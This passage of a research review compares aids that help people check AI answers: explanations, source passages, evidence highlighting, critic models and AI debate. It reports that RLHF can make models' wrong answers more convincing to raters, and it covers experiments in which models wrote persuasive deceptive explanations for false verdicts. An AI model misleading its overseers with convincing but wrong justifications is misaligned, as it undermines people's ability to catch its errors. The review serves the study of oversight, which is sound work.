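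The time saved is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers timed only correct judgements. In the explanation group, about 85% of the correct judgements were acceptances of right answers, compared with 71% in the passages group. If accepting a right answer takes less time than finding an error, this difference makes explanations look faster. The full article may also take less time per check in a larger table, since someone who has read it once can use it for every column.

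### What ends up in the table

When someone is building a dataset, missing an error is worse than rejecting a right answer, because the error stays in the data while the rejected answer only has to be looked up again. In this experiment, about 21% of the answers that people accepted with an explanation were wrong, compared with 11% with the full article and 9% with the passages.

Real error rates vary widely. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SciLire, a tool from the same agency that scientists use to extract data from papers. For each answer, SciLire shows the three paragraphs that BM25 ranks highest, with the matching words in bold, and a model writes an explanation if the user asks for one. In four projects, scientists changed between 3% and 35% of the extracted values. They may have missed some errors,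 so these are not exact error rates, but they suggest that a 30% error rate is within the range of ordinary use.

When the AI makes fewer errors, people shown the passages reject many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and people accept right answers and catch wrong ones at the rates in the table. With passages, they would catch about 40 errors but reject about 150 right answers. With the full article, they would catch 37 errors and reject 87 right answers. With explanations, they would reject only 18 right answers but catch only 20 errors.

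Explanations would give higher average accuracy than passages once the AI was right about 74% of the time, and higher than the full article once it was right about 82% of the time. The 74% figure is close to the break-even points in the 2023 and Google experiments, even though they used different materials and comparison aids.

### Simple answers and answers that combine several facts

Irons and colleagues also split the answers into two types. The location and the technology were *simple* answers, which a reader could usually check in one place. The threats, the main finding and the recommended actions were *synthesised* answers, which summarised or listed facts from several parts of the article.

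People with the full article, passages or explanations were about equally accurate on simple answers. On synthesised answers, people with the full article were the most accurate. They did significantly better than people with explanations (p = 0.02) and probably better than people with passages, though the difference from the passages group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

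The two short aids led to opposite errors on synthesised answers. People with explanations accepted far more of these answers than the other groups, while people with passages accepted significantly fewer than people with the full article, who were the only ones able to look for missing information. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with explanations accepted the AI's answer to avoid a difficult check, and that people with passages rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm.

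The wrong synthesised answers were also harder to catch because some were partly true. In the capercaillie study, researchers gave predators other food to keep them away from nests, which cut the share of nests raided from 53% to 22%. The wrong version of the main finding described the same feeding but reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. An explanation could support the part about feeding with accurate details without addressing the invented numbers.

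The researchers had not planned this split as a main test, and it is based on nine synthesised answers from three articles. Longer documents might change the result, since people are more likely to skim a 30-page paper than a short news article.

### A model told to justify the answer

Two details of the design limit what the experiment shows about AI explanations in general. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, GPT-OSS had written both the answers and the explanations. People who believed that a second AI kept confirming the first had a reason to trust the first one more, which may partly explain their higher trust ratings. No group learned the truth about the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the description mattered. (Whether a separate model gives safer help is a question in its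 own right.)

The instructions to GPT-OSS matter even more. The researchers gave it the whole article and the answer and asked it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It sometimes explained instead that the answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but they must have made some errors easy to catch. If one in five wrong answers came with such an explanation, and people caught 95% of those, they would have caught only about 28% of the other wrong answers.

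So the 41% measures how people respond to a model that mostly argues for whatever answer it is given. This can happen in practice, because many tools ask a model to find support for its own answer. But people might have caught many more errors if the model had been asked to look for faults using the same article. The wrong answers were also produced deliberately, whereas a model that has misread a document may repeat the misreading in its explanation.

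### Marking the evidence for and against

Some tools mark evidence in a text and leave the reader to decide what it means. These tools can still favour the AI's answer if they mark only supporting evidence.

In *HoT* (2025), a model repeated the question with its key facts highlighted and used matching highlights in its step-by-step answer. Sixty-three students judged answers to mathematics and reading questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw plain text. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised accuracy on right answers from 79% to 84%. But students caught only 55% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72% without them. The highlights seem to have made the answers look well supported, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

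*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a browser extension that highlights the evidence on the web page itself. A reader who clicks on a reference in the answer goes straight to the highlighted text or image. In a study of 92 people who worked with and without the highlighting, it raised accuracy over right and wrong answers together from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 to 67 seconds. By the same measure, highlights had lowered the students' accuracy from about 76% to 70%. The higher overall accuracy in *PageGuide* doesn't prove that people caught more of the wrong answers, though.

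The comparison conditions may explain much of the difference. Without the highlighting, people had to search a cluttered page for the evidence, so highlighting it saved them work. The students in the other study had a short question and little to search for. Highlights on the original page also leave the surrounding text visible, which may help a reader notice that the evidence doesn't fit.

*eTracer* (2026) tested highlights of evidence for and against AI answers, so it comes closer to showing how an aid could help people find faults. Thirty people read sentences from AI answers next to the source documents and decided whether to include each sentence unchanged. For 20 of the 35 sentences, the documents contained both supporting and contradicting evidence, and the researchers counted "do not include" as the right decision.

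| What people saw | Contradicted sentences left out | Other sentences included | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 27.9% | 73.0% | 114 |
| Supporting evidence highlighted | 23.4% | 77.6% | 91 |
| Supporting and contradicting evidence highlighted | 51.9% | 85.8% | 117 |

Highlighting only the supporting evidence saved time but did not help people catch contradictions. Highlighting the contradicting evidence as well helped them catch more than twice as many (p = 0.0003), but they took longer than with supporting highlights alone, probably because they stopped to read the conflicting text.

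People still included almost half of the contradicted sentences when the contradiction was marked in red. Some may have disagreed with the scoring rule and thought that good support in one document was enough. This may also explain the low rates in the other two conditions.

The highlights in this experiment came from human annotators, so they show what a nearly perfect fault-finder could achieve. A real model would miss some contradictions. The one that the researchers built to produce such highlights found 18 of the 24 naturally occurring contradictions in its test, and annotators had written most of the other contradictions on purpose. A real model would also raise false alarms. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw explanations arguing for the answer wrongly rejected only about 2% of correct answers, and a fault-finding model would probably raise that figure.

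## Explanations and sources supplied by the model being checked

In the CSIRO experiment, one model wrote both the answers and the explanations defending them. Most chatbots similarly supply both an answer and the reasons for it, and perhaps a few links. It isn't obvious that those reasons and links can help anyone find out whether the answer is wrong.

### One mistake behind both the answer and the reasons

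If a model has learned the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, it will probably give that year in its answer and again when asked to explain it. The explanation then agrees with the answer but adds no new evidence.

Training on human feedback may make the problem worse, because raters can only reward what seems right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that such training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who rate them.

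People may also mistake a model's explanation for a record of how it reached its answer, and so treat it as stronger evidence than it is. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues at Princeton University and Microsoft Research first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, all with technical knowledge, disagreed. One said that ChatGPT had only learned "to provide answers that look like an explanation".

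One reply to this argument is that a model's reasons can contradict its answer. In the 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, many people who had only GPT-3.5's explanation caught its errors by noticing such contradictions.

A second model used as a checker may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model misjudges 20 of 100 true-or-false claims, and a second, equally accurate model checks its verdicts. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second model would object to 16 of the 20 wrong verdicts and endorse the other 4. It would also object to 16 of the 80 right ones. But models learn from much of the same text, and some claims are hard for all of them. If the second model misjudged 12 of the same 20 claims, it would endorse those 12 wrong verdicts, and readers would see two models agree on them.

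### Explanations and links, separately and together

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of "Theta", an invented AI that was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both an explanation and links. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of these four formats. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

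To get difficult questions, the researchers wrote 32 based on children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half the people answered correctly.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

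Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, the increase on wrong answers was less than five points, which could be due to chance. Averaged over answers with and without sources, the increase was nearly seven points, and by a rough calculation a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI that was right 75% of the time. Four ways of presenting its advice, two of them with explanations, changed how often people followed it but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

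Sources shown without an explanation, by contrast, cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. They also raised agreement with right answers by about six points, but that increase wasn't statistically significant on its own. The evidence is stronger that sources affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002).

Even with no explanation or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people guessed wrong. Many participants would have given the wrong answer without Theta, and the researchers didn't ask them to answer before seeing Theta's answer or include a group that worked without it. The differences between the rows of the table are therefore more informative than the percentages.

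By the accuracy formula, an explanation alone gives higher average accuracy than sources alone once the AI is right about 75% of the time. This is close to the break-even points between explanations and evidence in the 2023, Google and CSIRO experiments. A designer can also provide both. Adding sources to an explanation made people slightly more accurate when Theta was right and about six points more accurate when it was wrong, but they took 13 to 23 seconds longer per question.

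### Most people never opened a source

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that included sources. In the earlier think-aloud study, the figure was 64%, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole gap.

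Reading the sources does not easily explain all of the benefit. People shown no sources got 19.5% of these questions right, about five percentage points less than people who had links and ignored them. This difference may be chance, or the people who ignored the links may more often have been those who already doubted Theta.

The quality of the sources probably mattered more than their presence. Kim and colleagues checked the web pages and found that they all existed and dealt with the question. The pages also tended to be accurate, though the researchers couldn't verify every statement. A reader who opened one could therefore find the right answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it.

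ChatGPT wrote the explanations, while the links came from Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with a language model. The researchers asked Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, and its links still led to accurate pages. A model can choose which pages to cite, but it can't change their content. Links therefore have an advantage over explanations, unless the model cites a page that repeats its mistake.

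Sources that seem to support a model's answer may make people more likely to accept it, even when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When they thought at least one did, physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But physicians also resisted incorrect advice less often when they thought a source supported it, 35% of the time compared with 92%.

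That study did not assign supporting sources at random, and the physicians themselves decided what counted as support. A doctor who already found the model's answer plausible may have been more willing to count its sources as support. The drop from 92% to 35% is still a reason not to expect links to reduce overreliance in every tool that provides them.

### Contradictions that people could have noticed

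Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. But it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which would put Brazil's share at roughly half.

People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). This gives limited support to the claim that a model's own explanation can expose its errors. Nine of the twelve explanations contained no contradiction. Even when there was one, people usually agreed with the wrong answer, although the texts were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge.

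Kim and colleagues also write that people relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. Average reliance without an explanation was about 73%, less than four points higher than with a contradictory one, and the difference could easily be chance. Contradictions therefore seem to remove most of an explanation's misleading effect, without making people clearly more accurate than they would be with the answer alone. The comparison is also based on only three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in ways unrelated to the contradictions.

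### Explanations written to defend a falsehood

The researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, as Irons and colleagues did with GPT-OSS. They say the results resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they asked the question without assigning an answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to study deception directly.

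Researchers had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, complete the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for 28 news headlines. This gave each headline one honest explanation and one deceptive one, where "deceptive" means only that the explanation defended the wrong verdict. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American healthcare organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 wrote that this was true because the organisation was planning a bus tour for a campaign with another name.

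The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw the AI's feedback and could then change their rating. About half the feedback was deceptive. One group saw only verdicts, and the other also saw explanations.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, the paper reports that the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. These drops may be overstated, because the statistical model allowed the effects to differ between true and false headlines, and the two figures may measure that difference. If so, the actual drops are about 1.0 and 0.4. Either way, the verdict changed belief more than the explanation did, but the explanation added substantially to the effect.

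Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading them. But someone who has already rated a false headline near 1 can't lower that rating much after an honest explanation, while a deceptive one can lead them to raise it by almost the whole scale. The larger changes may therefore reflect people's initial ratings. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

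Logically invalid explanations, whose reasons could be true while the verdict was false, worked less well than valid ones on false headlines (p = 0.02). So people were responding to the content of the explanations, not just the presence of reasons. For true headlines, the estimated effect of invalid logic was almost as large but not statistically significant, so the results give weak support to the paper's claim that logic matters only for false headlines.

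An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), covers 1,192 people, about half of whom judged trivia instead of headlines. One of its trivia examples wrongly labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and GPT-3's correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The published version gives results only for headlines, so such errors in the trivia don't affect them.

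The headline experiment shows the effect of good AI-generated arguments for a wrong verdict. It may exaggerate the harm from ordinary mistakes, because the researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept the most relevant and least repetitive ones. But it may also understate the harm from current models, which produce better writing than GPT-3 did.

### Training a model to find faults

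The same model can generate both an explanation supporting an answer and a critique of it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

To train CriticGPT, researchers needed examples with known errors, so they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT with a reward model, so a critique that missed the inserted bug was likely to score badly, however confident it sounded.

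CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced programmers reviewing the same code, who typically spent 50 minutes on each example. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more problems that were trivial or didn't exist. Programmers who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than programmers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

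CriticGPT was not very independent of ChatGPT, because both started from the same partly trained model. Even ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. This suggests that asking a model to look for faults can help even when a closely related model wrote the answer. The researchers didn't test an unrelated critic, so it's unclear whether one would catch more.

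McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases that person found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some second raters may also have accepted faults that CriticGPT had invented, since people can rely too much on a critique, just as they can on an explanation. They also warn that critic models might introduce consistent new biases into the ratings used for training.

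Later work has extended specialised checkers from code to facts. The Google fact-checker and the highlighting model built for *eTracer* are examples, but neither experiment compared a related checker with an unrelated one.

### Who wrote the aid, and who readers think wrote it

A direct test of independence would give people the same answers with explanations from either the model that produced the answers or a different one, while keeping the instructions, length and evidence constant. It isn't clear that anyone has run this experiment. In 2025, Danry and colleagues listed comparing explanations from different models and from human experts as future work.

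Several experiments have instead changed only what people were told about the author. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated how logical comments on news articles were, using a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Everyone saw the same comments, but the stated author differed between groups.

| Stated author | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
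|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. People rated bad arguments much more leniently when they thought a person had written them, and also spent about three minutes less on the task. The AI label did not make them noticeably stricter than no label, so labelling an explanation as AI-generated may do little to make readers check it.

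Other studies of AI labels have had conflicting results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults judged content less accurate when it had an AI label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make messages about American policy less persuasive, but its label described an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which may have offset any distrust. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people read AI-generated conversations about health without being told who wrote them. Those who guessed that an AI was involved found the conversations about as credible as did those who thought both speakers were human.

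These experiments compare AI authors with human ones or with no stated author. A fact-checking tool more often has to tell readers whether an explanation comes from the model that gave the answer or from a separate checker, but none of the experiments tested that difference.

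## Arguments for both answers

A model asked to defend an answer can usually produce some argument for it, even if the answer is wrong. One remedy is to have the model defend the other answer as well. The reader then sees the best case for each answer and has to weigh the two, because there is no single verdict to adopt.

AI safety researchers call the fuller version of this idea *debate*. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. Si and colleagues in effect showed their participants a one-round debate, since neither of the paired explanations replied to the other.

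### What two-sided arguments assume

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) state in *Confirmation bias* that showing both sides helps only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. The true side may be easier to argue because the evidence supports it, or the false side's faults may be easier to see once an opponent points them out. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) describe the second possibility in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* as the hope that keeping up a consistent deception is harder than exposing one.

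Neither advantage is certain. A false argument may depend on an invented fact that the reader can't check, and a true answer may be hard to defend in a few sentences if the proof is long or technical. Models trained to be truthful may also argue weakly for a false answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues made each debater keep to one line of reasoning because they expected the two sides would otherwise drift towards the same position.

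### Readers of long stories

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), an early test with people, found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each question. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for their assigned answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those defending wrong answers had a reason to be persuasive.

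The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, far too little to read the story. They saw the story alone, the story with both sides' extracts, or the story with the extracts and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and extracts but no arguments. In a later survey, judges who said they had read the extracts had been more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

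The extracts already covered both sides, since each writer had picked the lines that best supported one answer. In this experiment, then, arguments added nothing to a good selection of evidence for both sides, though seeing both sides may still help. Jain and colleagues later found something similar at Google, where quotations helped raters but a debate display did not.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they didn't answer each other. The team tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by having new writers attack the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen because they did well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement and could decline to answer. With extracts alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments added, they were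 right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers gave the judges a stronger reason to decline if unsure, the arguments made almost no difference to how often the judges were wrong. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, though with 16 judges the study could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers also graded a sample of the arguments and found that those for right answers were better on average. So the true side had the advantage that the theory requires, but it didn't help the judges. The arguments for wrong answers may have been good enough, since the average grade for all arguments was above 7 out of 10.

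### Reasons for and against an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a more favourable result. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer, so they gave secondary-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

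The study had five groups of 25 people, all of whom saw the AI's answer. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the raw text it produced before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a second DeepSeek model wrote afterwards. The fourth group's explanation supported the answer, while the fifth group's gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

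| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is true of the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not of the trace. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones, and they were as accurate overall as people who saw the two-sided explanation.

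The differences are also small for groups of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and the paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons. By a rough calculation, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% would arise by chance about three times in ten. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations would arise by chance about one time in eight, or more often after accounting for each person having judged several answers. The two-sided explanation had the best record on wrong answers, but this result is not yet established and is worth following up.

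One of the paper's examples shows how the true side can have an advantage. The AI had solved an integral correctly. The case for its answer went through the calculation, while the case against only listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve the result, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A reader who noticed this could tell which case was stronger without being able to do the integral.

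Two-sided explanations seemed to help people who didn't already know how to solve the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy was 64.0% with reasons for and against the answer and 47.4% with only the answer. Among those who said they knew the solution at once, accuracy was 61.5% with the two-sided explanations and 80.0% with only the answer. The 61.5% probably represents 8 correct judgements out of 13, far too few to show that reasons against the answer confuse people who know the subject.

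### When people know the AI is usually right

AIs used in practice are rarely wrong half the time, and people who rely on a more accurate one may be less willing to consider criticism of it. Recchia and colleagues therefore told participants that the model was correct most of the time, but not always. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions with two possible answers each, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. The model's answers, collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

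Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. Half of them then read model-written arguments for both answers. Before giving a final answer, everyone chatted with a model about the question and could press a button to ask it directly. People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that wasn't significant. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

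The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Each person saw only one such question. By a rough calculation, groups of 96 people would need to differ by at least 23 points to reach that level of significance. Since the overall gain was only four points, people probably did two or three points worse with the arguments on the questions the model got right, a loss too small for the experiment to detect.

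The group with both arguments had worse *calibration*: their stated probabilities were a poorer guide to whether they were right. The other group mostly trusted the model and reported high confidence, which helped their calibration because the model was right three times out of four. Recchia and colleagues point out that this might not help with a less accurate model.

### Research that strengthened a wrong belief

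Their second study gave people more time and access to the web, but no argument for the other side. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For every question, participants gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer with its reasons, gave a new probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list from GPT-4 of points they could look up to check its answer.

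After doing their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that people who confirmed one of GPT-4's statements may have counted that as support for its conclusion, although an answer can contain several true statements and still be wrong.

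On average, people put more probability on the right answer after the research, because GPT-4 was usually right and they moved towards its answer less when it was wrong. But the final scores, 74% without the list of points to check and 73% with it, suggest that people mostly ended up where GPT-4 had started.

Ten other people did the same work with web searches and no AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that seeing the answer first moves both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's accuracy. Two-sided arguments are meant to reduce this effect by giving people a reason to look for evidence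 against the answer too.

### Debates about Covid-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues studied people with strong opinions about Covid-19. From a pool of 650 they chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and gave them some of 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes masks work might be tempted to reject this claim, although it is consistent with that belief.

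In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied. In the comparison format, called *consultancy*, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers assigned, which was right about half the time. Judges could question the AI in both formats, and they gave an answer before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

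Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). The ten-point gap between the final scores is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for each judge taking part in several sessions. Debate came out 15 points ahead among people with mainstream views and about 5 points ahead among sceptics. The lead among sceptics wasn't significant, but this doesn't prove that debate works less well for them, because a direct test of whether the effect depended on people's views wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

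Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, and from wrong to right in about 15.5%. In consultancies, judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions.

More recent models may argue a false case better than GPT-4o did. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for debates about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person gave an answer before and after reading one debate. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

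The groups started from unequal scores, which makes the rise after debate look larger than it was. People who start below 50% on a two-answer question would improve by guessing at random. The percentages imply a group of 92, and if 92 people guessed at random, their score would be at least as far from 50% as 57.6% is about one time in six. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with others. When their answers from before the discussion are included, 324 people went from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing. Debate's lead over the single adviser is still uncertain, because only 80 people were in that comparison.

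Combining several people's judgements may add to the benefit. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes from groups of judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. A vote can help because a debate, unlike a single wrong explanation, gives each voter a reason to doubt the wrong side. Discussion among the judges after the debate added no measurable benefit.

### The right answers that people lose

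Two-sided arguments weaken the influence of the AI's verdict whether it is right or wrong. People catch more of the AI's errors but lose some of the help of correct explanations. Three of the experiments allow a comparison of this gain and loss. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people with a single adviser were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong, based on the published counts. A debate has no single adviser to be right or wrong, so its 70.1% accuracy is the comparison for both figures.

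| Experiment | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy above which one side alone does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | −14 points | +21 points | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | −6 points | +11 points | 64% |
| Rahman and colleagues | −14 points | +33 points | 70% |

The changes are for two-sided arguments relative to a single explanation or adviser. The last column is calculated from the accuracy formula and is only approximate, particularly for the exam problems, where both changes could be due to chance.

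Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in the AI's accuracy. Two-sided arguments had the higher average in the two experiments where the AI was right about half the time, and the lower average in the 2023 experiment, where GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims. If the AI had been equally accurate in all three, the difference would probably have been in the same direction each time.

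If a model is accurate, debate could cause many more misjudgments than it prevents. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 claims, and people respond as they did in the Covid-19 experiment. With a single adviser, they would misjudge about 31 of the model's 50 errors and 153 of its 950 right answers. With a debate, they would misjudge about 15 of the errors and 284 of the right answers. These figures might differ in practice, because people who learned that an adviser was right 95% of the time would probably trust it more than the judges in the experiment did.

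Recchia and colleagues found only a slight drawback, if any. Their participants could still ask for the model's answer after reading both arguments, so the arguments supplemented the answer rather than replacing it. This may preserve more of the benefit when the model is right. But a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and compared an adviser that chose its own answer with a debate over the same answer. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, the judges did better with the debate when the stronger model was wrong and worse when it was right, with no consistent advantage overall.

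### What the arguments give the reader

Two-sided arguments are more useful when they bring in evidence that the reader couldn't otherwise see. In the work that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a text that was hidden from the judge. One of these experiments, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, used the same collection of stories as Parrish and colleagues, whose judges already had the best extracts on their screens. When the debaters had no extra information, AI judges who read debates did not consistently do better than those who answered directly. The Covid-19 debaters could cite scientific sources, which may be one reason why their judges gained. No group in that experiment read the sources without the arguments, so it is unclear whether a plain list of passages would have done as well, as it did in the 2023 experiment.

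The choice of comparison also affects how good a debate looks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared several formats using an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after reading a case for one side, 62.0% after reading separate cases for both, and 65.7% after a debate where the sides could reply to each other. More than half of the nine-point gain came from showing both sides. Compared with the two separate cases, the debate improved accuracy by less than four points. People may respond differently from an AI judge.

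An adviser that researchers assign to the wrong side half the time is easy for debate to beat, because trusting it is no better than tossing a coin. Most products give the model's own answer, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with a method such as debate than with a leading model giving its own answer. The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because its explanations were about answers the AI had actually given. But the researchers selected those answers so that half were wrong, and two-sided explanations beat one-sided ones by only two points overall.

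## Questioning a model instead of reading a fixed explanation

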